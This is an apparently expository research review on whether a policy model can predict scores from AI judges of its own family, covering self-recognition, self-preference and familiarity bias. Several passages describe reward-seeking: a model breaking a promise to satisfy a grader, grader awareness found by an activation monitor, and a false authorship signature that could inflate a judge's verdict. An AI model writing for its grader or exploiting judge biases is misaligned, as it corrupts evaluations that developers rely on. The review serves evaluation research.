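# Self-recognition and the prediction of AI judges from the same model family

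## What it means for a model to predict a judge from its own family

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and it writes by predicting one token after another. An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the answers of language models, sometimes including its own. AI judges have taken over much of the work of human graders, who are slow and expensive. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* that AI judges are now routinely used in benchmarks, which rank models, and in post-training, which teaches a model that can already write to give better answers.

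A benchmark records the judge's scores without changing the model, while training uses them as rewards to change it. During training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which the model that writes the answers is called the *policy model*. This report also uses that term for the model that writes the answers in a benchmark.

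The policy and the judge often come from the same model family, so the policy may be able to predict the judge's grade by grading its own output.

### How policy and judge come to be related

Sometimes a model's judge is a copy of the model itself, called a *same-model judge*. *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for training models that reason about sound, uses a copy of the policy, the model being trained, to choose the better of two reasoning paths. These choices supply part of the policy's reward. *What Is Missing* (2026) compares a same-model judge that keeps its original weights with one that changes at every policy update. The paper predicts that the changing judge will make training less stable, because the standard shifts while the policy is learning to meet it.

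A *same-family judge* and the model it judges are different models from the same developer's line. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how an older Qwen model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored Qwen3's responses against a reference answer for some training tasks. Smaller research projects routinely do the same. In one training run in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen3-8B checks Qwen3-4B-Base's answers against a list of criteria, answering yes or no for each.

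Some benchmarks also use the same model as judge and contestant. *ComplexIF* (2026) tests how well models follow complicated instructions, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, is one of its three judges and one of its fourteen contestants. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 grade their own projects and each other's.

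The reasons for using a judge from the same family are mostly practical. A developer has its own models at hand, and the models strong enough to grade are largely the ones a benchmark ranks. *AudioRSI* also gives a principled reason, that using a copy of the policy as the critic keeps the critic's standard close to what the policy can do.

### Pairwise and individual scoring

A judge can either give a single answer a number, which is called individual scoring (or "direct assessment"), or pick the better of two answers, which is called pairwise scoring. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) cites earlier work in which pairwise verdicts tracked human preferences more closely than individual scores did.

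Either format can serve as a reward. One of the baselines in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a judge rate each response from 1 to 10, rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1, and trains on the result directly. *AudioRSI* starts from pairwise verdicts. The policy produces *K* reasoning paths for the same question, and each path earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss against every other path. The reward for path *k* is the average:

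$$R(k) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} r(k, j)$$

If there are five paths, a path that beats two of the others, ties with one and loses to one scores 2.5 / 4, or 0.625. A judge can also compare more than two at once. For part of *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, a GPT-5 grader picked the best of four submissions for a task.

Pairwise comparison and individual scoring both have quirks that matter for predicting a judge. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to compare two news summaries. When the summaries changed places, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases and Llama 2 in 89%. They therefore asked every question in both orders and averaged the model's confidence. For individual scoring, they weighted each rating from 1 to 5 by the probability the model gave it, so a summary gets 4.4 if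 the judge puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5.

### Four separate abilities and tendencies

*Self-recognition* is telling one's own text from text by other models or people. It also comes in both formats, where a model is asked either which of two texts it wrote or whether it wrote a single text. Panickssery and colleagues say they use "self" in an empirical sense, without claiming that a model has any notion of itself, and nothing below depends on a stronger sense.

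*Self-preference* means that a judge rates its own text higher than the text's quality warrants, so a high self-rating alone does not show it. *ComplexIF* finds no clear sign of self-preference in GPT-OSS 120B, although that judge gave itself a pass rate 2.8 points above the average of the other two judges. The judge also gave Qwen3.5 4B, an unrelated and weaker model, 3.9 points more than the other judges did, and it gave Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest contestant, 3.4 points less. *ComplexIF* concludes that this judge squeezes all scores toward the middle. In the worst case, called *harmful self-preference*, a judge chooses its own wrong answer over another model's right one.

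*Familiarity* is how easily a judge predicts a text token by token, whoever wrote it. The standard measure is *perplexity*. For a text of *N* tokens, where the model gives each token $x_i$ a probability in view of the tokens before it,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A model that gives each token in a text a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 on that text, as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations at each step. Lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model.

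In *judge prediction*, a policy model predicts the score or verdict that a judge will give its answer. *RPRA* (2026) has a model predict the judge's grade from the user's query alone, before the answer exists.

Recognition, preference, familiarity and prediction can occur separately in people too. Suppose that Marta writes short stories and sits on the jury of a local competition where entries are anonymous. She recognizes her own story at once but shows no preference for it, giving it the middling mark it deserves. Years later she finds an unsigned story of hers in a drawer, doesn't remember writing it, and rates it much too highly because it ends the way she thinks stories should. She prefers her own work here without recognizing it. A stranger's detective story is so formulaic that she could finish most of its sentences, but it bores her, so it is only familiar. She also knows that Tom,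 another juror, marks down anything in the present tense, so she can predict his mark for a story that she didn't write, doesn't like and couldn't have guessed a line of.

### The argument in four steps

A policy can arguably use its own taste to predict a related judge. "Liking" here means the score that the policy would give in the judge's place.

1. The policy can tell which text is typical of it.
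2. It prefers that text.
3. A same-family judge shares the preference.
4. So the policy's own liking forecasts the judge's score.

The family becomes relevant at step 3. *Play Favorites* (2025) suggests that judges may favor their own family because models with a common architecture or common training data might share an "evaluation lens". *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested for such a preference with judges that saw text by other models in their family but never their own. It estimated the *family lift*, the extra support an answer gets from a same-family judge compared with judges of other families scoring the same answer, at between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points in the four families tested.

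Even if the first three steps hold, step 4 could be true without any family effect, because a policy that can tell good answers from bad ones will predict any competent judge's scores fairly well, whoever built the judge. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Base predict the scores of GPT-5.4, a judge from a different developer, so any success it had was not due to family. The four-step channel is real only if the policy's liking for an answer predicts the scores of a judge from its own family better than those of an equally competent judge from another family.

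The second gap is between predicting how well a policy will score overall and predicting which of its own answers will score higher. Suppose a same-family judge adds half a point to everything the policy writes, so that two answers that deserved a 6 and an 8 get 6.5 and 8.5. Knowing this could help the policy predict its average score, or predict that it will beat another model's answer in a close pairwise contest, but not which of its own answers will do better. In the *AudioRSI* scheme, a uniform bonus cancels out because both sides of every comparison come from the same policy. The bonus would help a policy choose among its own drafts only if it were larger for more typical drafts. Panickssery and colleagues, like Awuni and colleagues, compare text by different authors, so their results do not establish that a judge favours the more typical drafts of a single author.

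### The tacit and the explicit version

The argument has two versions, and they require very different things of the policy.

In the tacit version, the policy's own preference stands in for the judge's. Two thermometers from the same faulty batch both read two degrees high, so each predicts the other's reading better than it predicts the temperature, even though neither contains any information about the other. Likewise, a policy's rating of its own answer may be close to a related judge's rating because similar training gave both the same leanings. Step 1 then requires only that typical text get a higher rating. The policy need not be able to say whose text it is.

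In the explicit version, the policy works from the knowledge or a guess that the judge is from its own family, and predicts that the judge will probably rate the answer as the policy would. Unlike the tacit version, this requires a usable estimate of the policy's own leanings and some clue to the judge's identity, perhaps from the prompt or the style of the judge's written feedback. It is also more flexible, because the policy can drop the assumption of similarity if the judge turns out to be from another family. One way to test for the explicit version is to keep the answer fixed and change only what the policy believes about the judge's identity, which should change the forecast only if it is explicit.

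A model can reason about its grader without writing any of the reasoning down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations picked up signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. If such a model inferred that its judge was from its own family, its prediction would be explicit rather than tacit, whether or not it wrote the inference down.

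### Why a good forecast matters

Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that can predict its score could pick the best of its own drafts, withhold an answer when it expects a low score, or pass a hard question to a stronger model, all without paying for a call to the judge.

A model that can predict its grader can also write for the grader instead of for the task. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model *reward-seeking* if it represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker and a well-behaved model produce identical output, so the researchers tested cases where the two conflict. They fine-tuned copies of a model on invented documents. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other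 the preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time after fine-tuning on documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when the grader in the documents rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier checkpoint were 40% and 24%.

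Those beliefs came from planted documents and had nothing to do with family resemblance. The experiment is therefore evidence about what a model may do with a forecast, not about whether it can derive one from the preferences of a related model. If the four-step argument is right, a model could form such forecasts without anyone supplying them. This ability would also be hard to train away, because a policy that correctly anticipates its grader earns high reward, which leaves training nothing to penalise.

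The tacit version falls outside this definition of reward-seeking because the policy doesn't represent a grader, but it carries its own risk. If the policy and judge share a blind spot, the policy's review of its own draft will miss the same errors as the judge. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that a policy with a similar model as its judge could ignore the judge's feedback and optimise directly for the flawed representation of the goal that both models share. They see no bound on how far this could go, but they did not test it.

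How seriously to take any of this depends on why judges favour their own text. On the recognition view, a judge favours its own text because it recognises it as its own. Panickssery and colleagues proposed this view after finding that recognition and preference rise together. On the familiarity view, a judge favours text it finds easy to predict, which usually includes its own. On the measurement view, most of the apparent favouritism is measurement error, which comes from counting better answers or a judge's ordinary mistakes as bias.

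## The view that judges favour text they recognise as their own

Before 2024, researchers had noticed that judges gave their own text high marks in chatbot benchmarks and summarisation. To test whether recognition was the cause, Panickssery and colleagues changed how well a model recognises its own text and checked whether its preference for that text changed too. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2, so the results describe the judges of 2023 and 2024, which were much weaker than today's.

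### How the study measured recognition and preference

The study used 2,000 news articles, half from the XSUM dataset and half from CNN/DailyMail ("CNN" below), each with a human-written summary. Each model also summarised the articles, in one sentence for XSUM and in three or four short lines for CNN. The researchers removed bullet points and opening phrases such as "Here are some highlights", and matched the punctuation to that of the human summaries, to make it harder to identify the author from the formatting.

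In the pairwise tests, a model saw an article, its own summary and a summary by another model or a human, with no names attached. One prompt asked which summary the model had written, and a separate prompt asked which it preferred. The answer had to be "1" or "2". The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each of these tokens. Let *a* be the share of that probability on the model's own summary when it comes first, and *b* the share when it comes second. The confidence score is the average:

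$$c = \frac{a + b}{2}$$

Suppose a model puts 90% on its own summary when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. It answers "1" both times, so its verdict depends entirely on position, but its score is 0.6, a slight lean towards its own text. Order swayed all three models. GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. Llama 2's scores therefore mostly reflect small shifts in probability that don't change its verdict, which follows position.

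### Recognition and preference before any training

Panickssery and colleagues report that GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Its confidence scores for recognition, a different measure, were 0.672 on XSUM and 0.747 on CNN. The other two models also beat 50% accuracy, but their confidence scores were all between 0.48 and 0.54, close to guessing.

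Human summaries were the easiest for all three models to distinguish from their own, and Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of the other models. Some of the measured self-recognition is therefore the ability to tell machine prose from human prose, which wouldn't help a judge tell one model from another.

GPT-4 also had the strongest preference for its own summaries, with scores of 0.705 on XSUM and 0.912 on CNN. Llama 2 had almost none. GPT-3.5 leaned towards its own summaries on XSUM (0.582) and away from them on CNN (0.431), where its recognition score was also slightly below one half. The recognition view predicts this pattern, but three models are too few to establish it.

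GPT-4 might have favoured its own summaries because they were better. To check, the researchers had 20 crowd workers make 900 pairwise comparisons of the models' summaries. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 57% of the time and Llama 2 63% of the time, and GPT-3.5 beat Llama 2 58% of the time. The researchers conclude that GPT-4's preference is out of proportion to the difference in quality. I don't think the win rates alone support that conclusion, since GPT-4's scores also include comparisons with human summaries, which the crowd workers did not rate. Also, when one model's summaries are slightly but genuinely better, people who often disagree with each other can prefer them only 57% of the time, while a consistent judge could prefer them nearly every time.

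A better argument compares two judges on the same pairs. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed about the quality of both summaries in a pair, the confidence each put on its own would add up to 1. For example, if both gave GPT-4's summary 0.6, both would give GPT-3.5's 0.4. The sums were above 1, so a shared and accurate view of quality can't explain the scores. The judges may still have been making ordinary mistakes, and Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, attribute most of the self-preference in this and three other studies to judges' uncertainty.

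Both effects were weaker when the models saw one summary at a time. GPT-4 nearly always answered no when asked whether it had written a given summary. Its average confidence in "yes" stayed below 0.2 for every author, including itself, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 averaged above 0.7 for every author. When rating summaries from 1 to 5, the models showed only a slight preference for their own over those of other models. To compare these ratings with the pairwise results, the researchers divided a model's rating of its own summary by the sum of its ratings for both summaries. On XSUM, GPT-4 scored 0.51 against GPT-3.5, roughly equivalent to rating its own summary 4 and GPT-3.5's 3.84. Against human summaries it scored 0.596, roughly equivalent to ratings of 4 and 2.7.

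### Training a model to recognise itself

In the main experiment, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which means they trained the models further on a small set of examples. They used 2, 10 or 500 examples to train the models to answer the recognition question correctly, and set aside 500 articles from each dataset for testing. The models were never trained to judge which summary was better, so a change in their preferences would suggest that recognition affects preference.

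GPT-3.5's preferences did change after training on 500 examples from XSUM. Its recognition score on that dataset rose from 0.535 to 0.896, and its preference for its own summaries rose from 0.582 to 0.898. Both scores also rose on articles from the other dataset, to 0.738 for recognition and 0.750 for preference. The table gives GPT-3.5's scores after training on CNN articles, including three control tasks unrelated to authorship.

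| Training on CNN articles | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.481 | 0.431 | 0.535 | 0.582 |
| Recognition, 2 examples | 0.497 | 0.423 | 0.620 | 0.587 |
| Recognition, 10 examples | 0.587 | 0.487 | 0.649 | 0.627 |
| Recognition, 500 examples | 0.959 | 0.970 | 0.764 | 0.787 |
| Readability | 0.617 | 0.629 | 0.450 | 0.416 |
| Length | 0.169 | 0.188 | 0.574 | 0.572 |
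| Vowel count | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.608 | 0.586 |

When the researchers plotted recognition against preference for all their fine-tuned models, the points fell roughly along a straight line. The two scores were never more than 0.10 apart for GPT-3.5, but were up to 0.27 apart for Llama 2.

Llama 2 also learned less than the paper claims. The text puts both models above 90% accuracy after 500 examples. That is true of GPT-3.5, but Llama 2's highest recognition score after that much training was 0.793. Even counting only answers that stayed the same when the summaries were swapped, its best result was 89%. So most of the evidence that preference keeps rising with recognition up to the highest scores comes from GPT-3.5.

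The researchers also considered whether the causation could run the other way, with fine-tuning making the models write better summaries, which they then recognised by their quality. To test this, they had judges compare summaries written before and after fine-tuning. Among the runs that had not damaged the model's writing, the average preference for the new summaries was 0.46, so the judges slightly preferred the old ones.

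This makes better writing an unlikely explanation, but preference could still cause apparent recognition in another way. A model that can't tell which summary is its own may pick the one it likes better, assuming it would have written the good one. Comparing old summaries with new ones can't detect this, because the model can guess this way without any change in its writing.

### Swapping the labels

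In another test, the researchers changed only what the judge was told about authorship. They put a label such as "GPT-4's summary" after each text and sometimes swapped the two labels. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary was 0.73 with true labels and 0.32 with swapped ones, so it tended to favour whichever summary carried its name. GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.61 to 0.46. This is fairly direct evidence that a judge's belief about authorship can change its verdict.

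On CNN, swapping the labels lowered GPT-4's preference for its own summaries only from 0.94 to 0.89, so it still strongly preferred them when they were labelled as someone else's. Its preference without labels had also been stronger on CNN than on XSUM. GPT-4 may have recognised its own summaries and disregarded the false labels, which would fit the recognition view, but the study doesn't test that. The swap had little effect on Llama 2's preference on either dataset. Llama 2's preference for its own XSUM summaries was above 0.8 with either correct or swapped labels but 0.51 without labels, and the paper does not explain why.

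True labels raised GPT-4's preference for its own summaries by only about 0.03 on each dataset, and GPT-3.5's by about the same amount. If recognition produces the preference, one would expect labels to raise GPT-3.5's preference more, since GPT-3.5 could barely recognise its own summaries without them.

Model names also have reputations. GPT-4 may favour a text labelled "GPT-4" because it associates the name with good work, without connecting the name to itself. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by using labels that named no model, and still found that the labels changed scores.

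### Does recognition cause the preference?

The control tasks were meant to show that fine-tuning in general wasn't responsible for the result. Panickssery and colleagues trained some models on length, vowel count and readability, and others to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. All of these models showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference as the ones trained on recognition. The researchers take this as support for their view, because a control task that raised preference without raising recognition would have suggested another cause.

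I think the control tasks are a problem for the causal claim. A model that always answers "1" scores exactly 0.5 on both self-recognition and self-preference, so it would fall on the line relating them whether or not recognition affected preference. The other controls changed both scores a lot without teaching the model anything about authorship. After GPT-3.5 was trained to count vowels in CNN articles, its recognition score on those articles was 0.176. A model that had only lost the ability to recognise its own summaries would score about 0.5, but this one confidently picked the other author's summary, both when asked which it had written and when asked which it preferred.

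One possible explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model more confident in general. The researchers saw confidence grow in the models they trained on recognition, and a general increase would push both scores further from 0.5 on whichever side they started. This fits the vowel-count model, since GPT-3.5 already leaned slightly against its own CNN summaries, but not the readability model, whose scores on the same articles crossed to the other side of 0.5.

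Another explanation is that a fine-tuned model keeps answering the question it was trained on. The prompts for recognition, preference and the control tasks share instructions and layout, and differ mainly in the question. If GPT-3.5 has learned to choose the summary with more vowels, it may keep choosing that summary whatever the question is, and its recognition and preference scores will then move together. A model trained to pick its own summary might also keep picking it when asked which one it prefers. That would produce the straight line even if recognition had no effect on preference.

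This explanation is also incomplete. After training on the length of XSUM summaries, GPT-3.5 changed its answer when the order of the options changed in 60% of recognition questions but only 16% of preference questions, so it was not treating the two questions as identical. Still, the experiment doesn't show whether the model's preferences had changed or it was still partly doing the task it was trained on.

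Panickssery and colleagues anticipate part of this objection in their preprint. They point out that if a model recognises its own text by its wordiness, training it to judge wordiness should raise both recognition and preference, and wordiness would then be part of how recognition works. This is reasonable if the model really uses that cue. But without independent evidence of which cues the model uses, any property that moves both scores could be treated as one, and the control tasks could never count against the theory.

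#### Evidence from individual summaries

Panickssery and colleagues argue that being better at recognising its own text makes a model more biased towards that text overall. A stronger claim is that a judge prefers a particular summary because it recognises that summary as its own. The first claim can be true without the second, but the second is more useful for predicting a score.

The researchers used Kendall's τ, a measure of how far two rankings agree, to see whether recognition and preference go together from one summary to the next. The rankings agree on a pair of articles if the article where the model is more confident that it recognises its own summary is also the one where it prefers its own summary more strongly. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of pairs on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 had a τ of 0.41 on XSUM, so the rankings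 agreed on about 70% of pairs.

The correlation was positive for every fine-tuned model, but the researchers report no meaningful change in it as recognition improved. For Llama 2 it stayed between about 0.5 and 0.7, but for GPT-3.5 on XSUM it rose to τ = 0.69 after two training examples from that dataset and 0.74 after 500. Most of that increase came before recognition had improved much. If recognising a summary made the model prefer it, I would expect the correlation to strengthen as recognition went from poor to nearly perfect.

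GPT-4's results on CNN raise a further difficulty. It preferred its own summary in both orders for 87.7% of pairs but identified it in both orders for only 59.5%. In at least 28% of pairs, then, GPT-4 consistently preferred a summary that it did not consistently recognise. It may have weakly recognised those summaries as its own, but something else could equally have caused the preference.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Panickssery and colleagues posted a summary of their work, suggested what that might be. A model grading another model's answer to a subjective question in effect answers the question itself and compares the two answers. Two copies of the same model tend to give similar answers, and so to approve of each other's. For a news summary, the judge may favour the version that includes the facts it would have included. This is the tacit version of the four-step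 argument, and it requires no recognition. It doesn't obviously explain the effect of swapped labels on XSUM, though, so belief about authorship and similarity of judgement may both matter.

#### What the researchers claim

Panickssery and colleagues say that correlation alone does not prove that recognition causes the preference, and that proving it would take tools, not yet available then, for examining a model's internal mechanisms. They also say that their control experiments cannot support a causal claim about individual examples. For that, they propose rewording a model's text so that the model no longer recognises it, then checking whether the preference falls. Mahbub and Feng (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, after finding that recognition was correlated with harmful self-preference.

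The paper gives no error bars, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret. It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond news summaries. The researchers cite an earlier test with ten-sentence fables in which GPT-3.5 recognised its own work better than GPT-4 did, the reverse of their own finding. GPT-4 was right less than half the time in that test. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), which tested a larger group of models on several tasks, found no general self-preference. It suggests the disagreement might come from the summarisation task, the short and structured texts, the small number of models or differences between model versions.

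### What this means for a policy model

If the recognition view is correct, a policy model with a same-model judge can predict part of its score simply by estimating how recognisable its answer is. This works because the judge and the policy have the same ability to recognise the text. An answer that the policy would easily recognise as its own should do better against another model's answer than its quality alone would justify.

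This would be most useful in a benchmark where the judge compares the policy with other models or with people. It is less clearly useful in training, where the judge often compares several answers by the same policy, and an equal bonus to each cancels out. The correlations for individual summaries don't show whether the more recognisable of two drafts would win, because each article came with a different competing summary. GPT-4 may have been confident that a summary was its own only because the other one obviously wasn't.

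A policy with information that its judge is the same model might also identify itself, for instance by signing its answer. The label results suggest that this would help GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 very little, by about 0.03 in a pairwise comparison. A false signature could have a much larger effect, since GPT-4 favoured the XSUM summary labelled with its name even when someone else had written it.

With a same-family judge, self-recognition could help the policy only if the judge mistook the policy's text for its own or also favoured text it recognised as coming from its family. The study tested neither possibility. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 belong to the same family, but every pairwise test included one of the judge's own summaries, so no judge had to choose between a summary by another model in its family and one by a model outside it.

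Evidence on whether GPT-4 confuses GPT-3.5's text with its own is limited. In pairwise tests, GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from Llama 2's no more easily than from GPT-3.5's, although the researchers had expected a less similar model to be easier to distinguish. When GPT-4 saw one summary at a time, GPT-3.5's were the hardest to separate from its own on both datasets. On XSUM, its recognition score was 0.526 against GPT-3.5, 0.561 against Anthropic's Claude 2 and 0.638 against Llama 2. On CNN, the scores were much closer together, at 0.602, 0.634 and 0.619 respectively.

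## The view that judges favour text that is easy for them to predict

A judge can favour its own text without knowing who wrote it. A language model writes by choosing tokens to which it gives high probability, so its own answers are usually easy for it to predict. If it gives higher marks to text that it can predict easily, it will favour its own answers, along with any other text that is just as predictable to it.

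The familiarity view requires less of the judge than the recognition view does. Judges often see no author names, and many can barely pick out their own text when asked, but every language model computes token probabilities as it reads. The view can also explain the link that Panickssery and colleagues found between recognition and preference. When a model is asked which of two summaries it wrote, it may choose the one it finds easier to predict, and then choose the same one when asked which is better. The two scores would then be correlated without either causing the other. The view can also explain why GPT-4 consistently preferred CNN summaries that it did not consistently recognise as its own.

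### What makes a text easy to predict

The perplexity of an answer of *N* tokens can be written without the logarithm, as the product of its token probabilities raised to the power $-1/N$. Suppose a user asks where in Italy to spend a weekend, and each word of the answer is one token. A judge gives the words of "Go to Rome" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. Their product is 0.12, so the perplexity is $0.12^{-1/3}$, or about 2. The judge gives the words of "Rome awaits you" probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.5. Their product is 0.001, so the perplexity is 10. Both answers recommend Rome, but on the familiarity view the judge should tend to score the first one higher, whoever wrote it.

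A standard identity from information theory shows why a model's own text tends to be easy for it. If *A* is the author and *J* the judge, the judge's average surprise at the author's answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}\left[-\log p_J(x)\right] = H(A) + D_{\text{KL}}(A \,\|\, J)$$

The first term, the author's entropy, measures how varied the author's answers are. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the author's habits differ from the judge's, and it is zero when the judge is the author. A judge's own text therefore has an advantage, but the advantage is small over an author with similar habits, and a more formulaic author can overcome it through lower entropy.

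### Earlier studies of likelihood and familiarity

The idea that judges overrate probable text is slightly older than the recognition studies. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) subtracted human scores from a judge's scores and checked whether the difference grew with the probability of the text. Its bias score is a rank correlation from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. GPT-3.5's bias was 0.38 and Llama 2's was 0.17 when they judged sentences written from structured data, and 0.43 and 0.21 when they judged corrections of ungrammatical sentences.

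GPT-3.5 did not expose its token probabilities, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2's instead. These predicted GPT-3.5's scoring errors better than Llama 2's own, which suggests that much of the familiarity that biases scores is shared by many models. The measure uses the probability of the whole text and, unlike perplexity, does not adjust for length, so part of the bias may be a preference for short answers.

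Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, called the effect *familiarity bias*, after the psychological finding that people come to like things simply because they have met them before. They had GPT-4 rate 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles and compared its ratings with those of human experts. The collection dates from 2021, so GPT-4 wrote none of the summaries. The summaries that GPT-4 rated 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15, compared with 5.34 for those it rated 5. The experts' ratings were much less closely tied to perplexity, with averages of 6.80 and 6.36 for the same two scores.

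GPT-4 also gave lower ratings to summaries of articles that were hard to predict, although a summariser can't control how predictable the article is. The experts' ratings showed no such pattern. Here too, the perplexities came from an older OpenAI model used as a stand-in.

### Wataoka and colleagues' test

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) connected these findings to self-preference. The study used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same question. Eight of the models in that dataset judged the pairs in both orders.

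#### Measuring bias against human votes

The researchers adapted their measure from a definition of fairness called equal opportunity, which requires a classifier to be equally accurate for different groups. Here the two groups are the judge's own answers and everyone else's:

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{humans pick own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{humans pick other})$$

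GPT-4 had the strongest bias. When people preferred its answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 94.5%. When they preferred the other model's answer, it agreed in only 118 of 278, or 42.5%. The difference between these rates gives GPT-4 a bias score of 0.520. Two open models, Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, came next. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7b scored fairly close to zero. The remaining three, oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, had negative scores, so they underrated their own answers.

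These scores are hard to interpret because an unbiased judge can get a high one if its own answers are usually better. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and human voters and an impartial judge each independently pick the better answer 90% of the time. People would choose GPT-4's answer 860 times, and the judge would agree in 770 of those cases, about 90%. They would choose the other answer 140 times, mostly by mistake, and the judge would agree in only 50, about 36%. The bias score would be 0.54, slightly higher than GPT-4's actual score. An unbiased model whose answers are usually worse would get a negative score for the same reason. The ranking of the eight models may therefore partly reflect how good their answers were.

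#### Comparing answers by perplexity

To test the familiarity view, Wataoka and colleagues computed the perplexity of both answers in each pair and sorted the pairs by the difference. They then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer at each level of difference. They excluded GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which did not provide the necessary probabilities, leaving six judges.

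Vicuna-7b, Vicuna-13b, Koala-13b and oasst-pythia-12b all favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. StableLM showed no clear tendency to favour them, and the researchers' text and captions give conflicting results for Dolly. Llama 2 and Llama 3 judges also followed perplexity more closely than people did. The dataset contained no answers from Llama 2 or Llama 3, so self-recognition can't explain their preference.

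The researchers next separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. At a given difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose their own answer about as often as they chose another model's. The exceptions were again Dolly and StableLM. Each judge's own answers were, on average, easier for it to predict. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that judges prefer their own answers because they prefer familiar text in general.

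This is good evidence that authorship adds little once perplexity is taken into account, at least for four small chat models from 2023. It is weaker evidence that perplexity itself causes the preference. If answers that are easier to predict also tend to be slightly better, a consistent judge would follow perplexity more closely than noisy human voters do. The study also couldn't test its explanation on GPT-4, which had by far the largest bias score.

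Oasst-pythia-12b overrated low-perplexity text and predicted its own text more easily, yet its self-preference score was negative. The familiarity view implies a positive score, unless the model's answers were poor enough to lower it, as in the example above.

### Where the two views make different predictions

If familiarity is the cause, judges should favour another author's text as much as their own when both are equally easy to predict. The recognition view predicts that they would still favour their own. Besides Wataoka and colleagues' comparison, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) gives some support for a general preference that extends beyond the judge's own text. Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. All five chose GPT-4's product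 descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

Żatuchin estimated that models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), after allowing for how appealing each author's text was in general and how much each judge liked model text in general. This fits a taste that models share, but it doesn't confirm the familiarity view, because the experiment didn't measure perplexity. Familiarity should also lead a model to favour its own text somewhat, if that text is noticeably easier for it to predict than other models' text. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company with a commercial interest in the question.

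The two views also differ on what should happen when two texts are equally easy for the judge to predict. On the familiarity view, the favour should disappear, while on the recognition view, the judge should still favour the text it recognises. Familiarity can't explain the label effects that Chae and colleagues found, because a label doesn't change the thing being judged. It also doesn't fully explain why judges favour their own family. Awuni and colleagues found that the estimated effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61% when they adjusted for how easily the judge predicted each answer, which leaves part of the effect unexplained.

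A third difference is that familiarity comes in degrees, so a judge should favour other models' text more the closer their writing habits are to its own. Recognition would produce this pattern only if the judge mistook similar text for its own. Text from their own family was easier for Awuni and colleagues' judges to predict, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for text from other families.

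Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested the relation between similarity and scores across 9 judges and 39 models. They measured similarity by how often two models chose the same answers to multiple-choice questions:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

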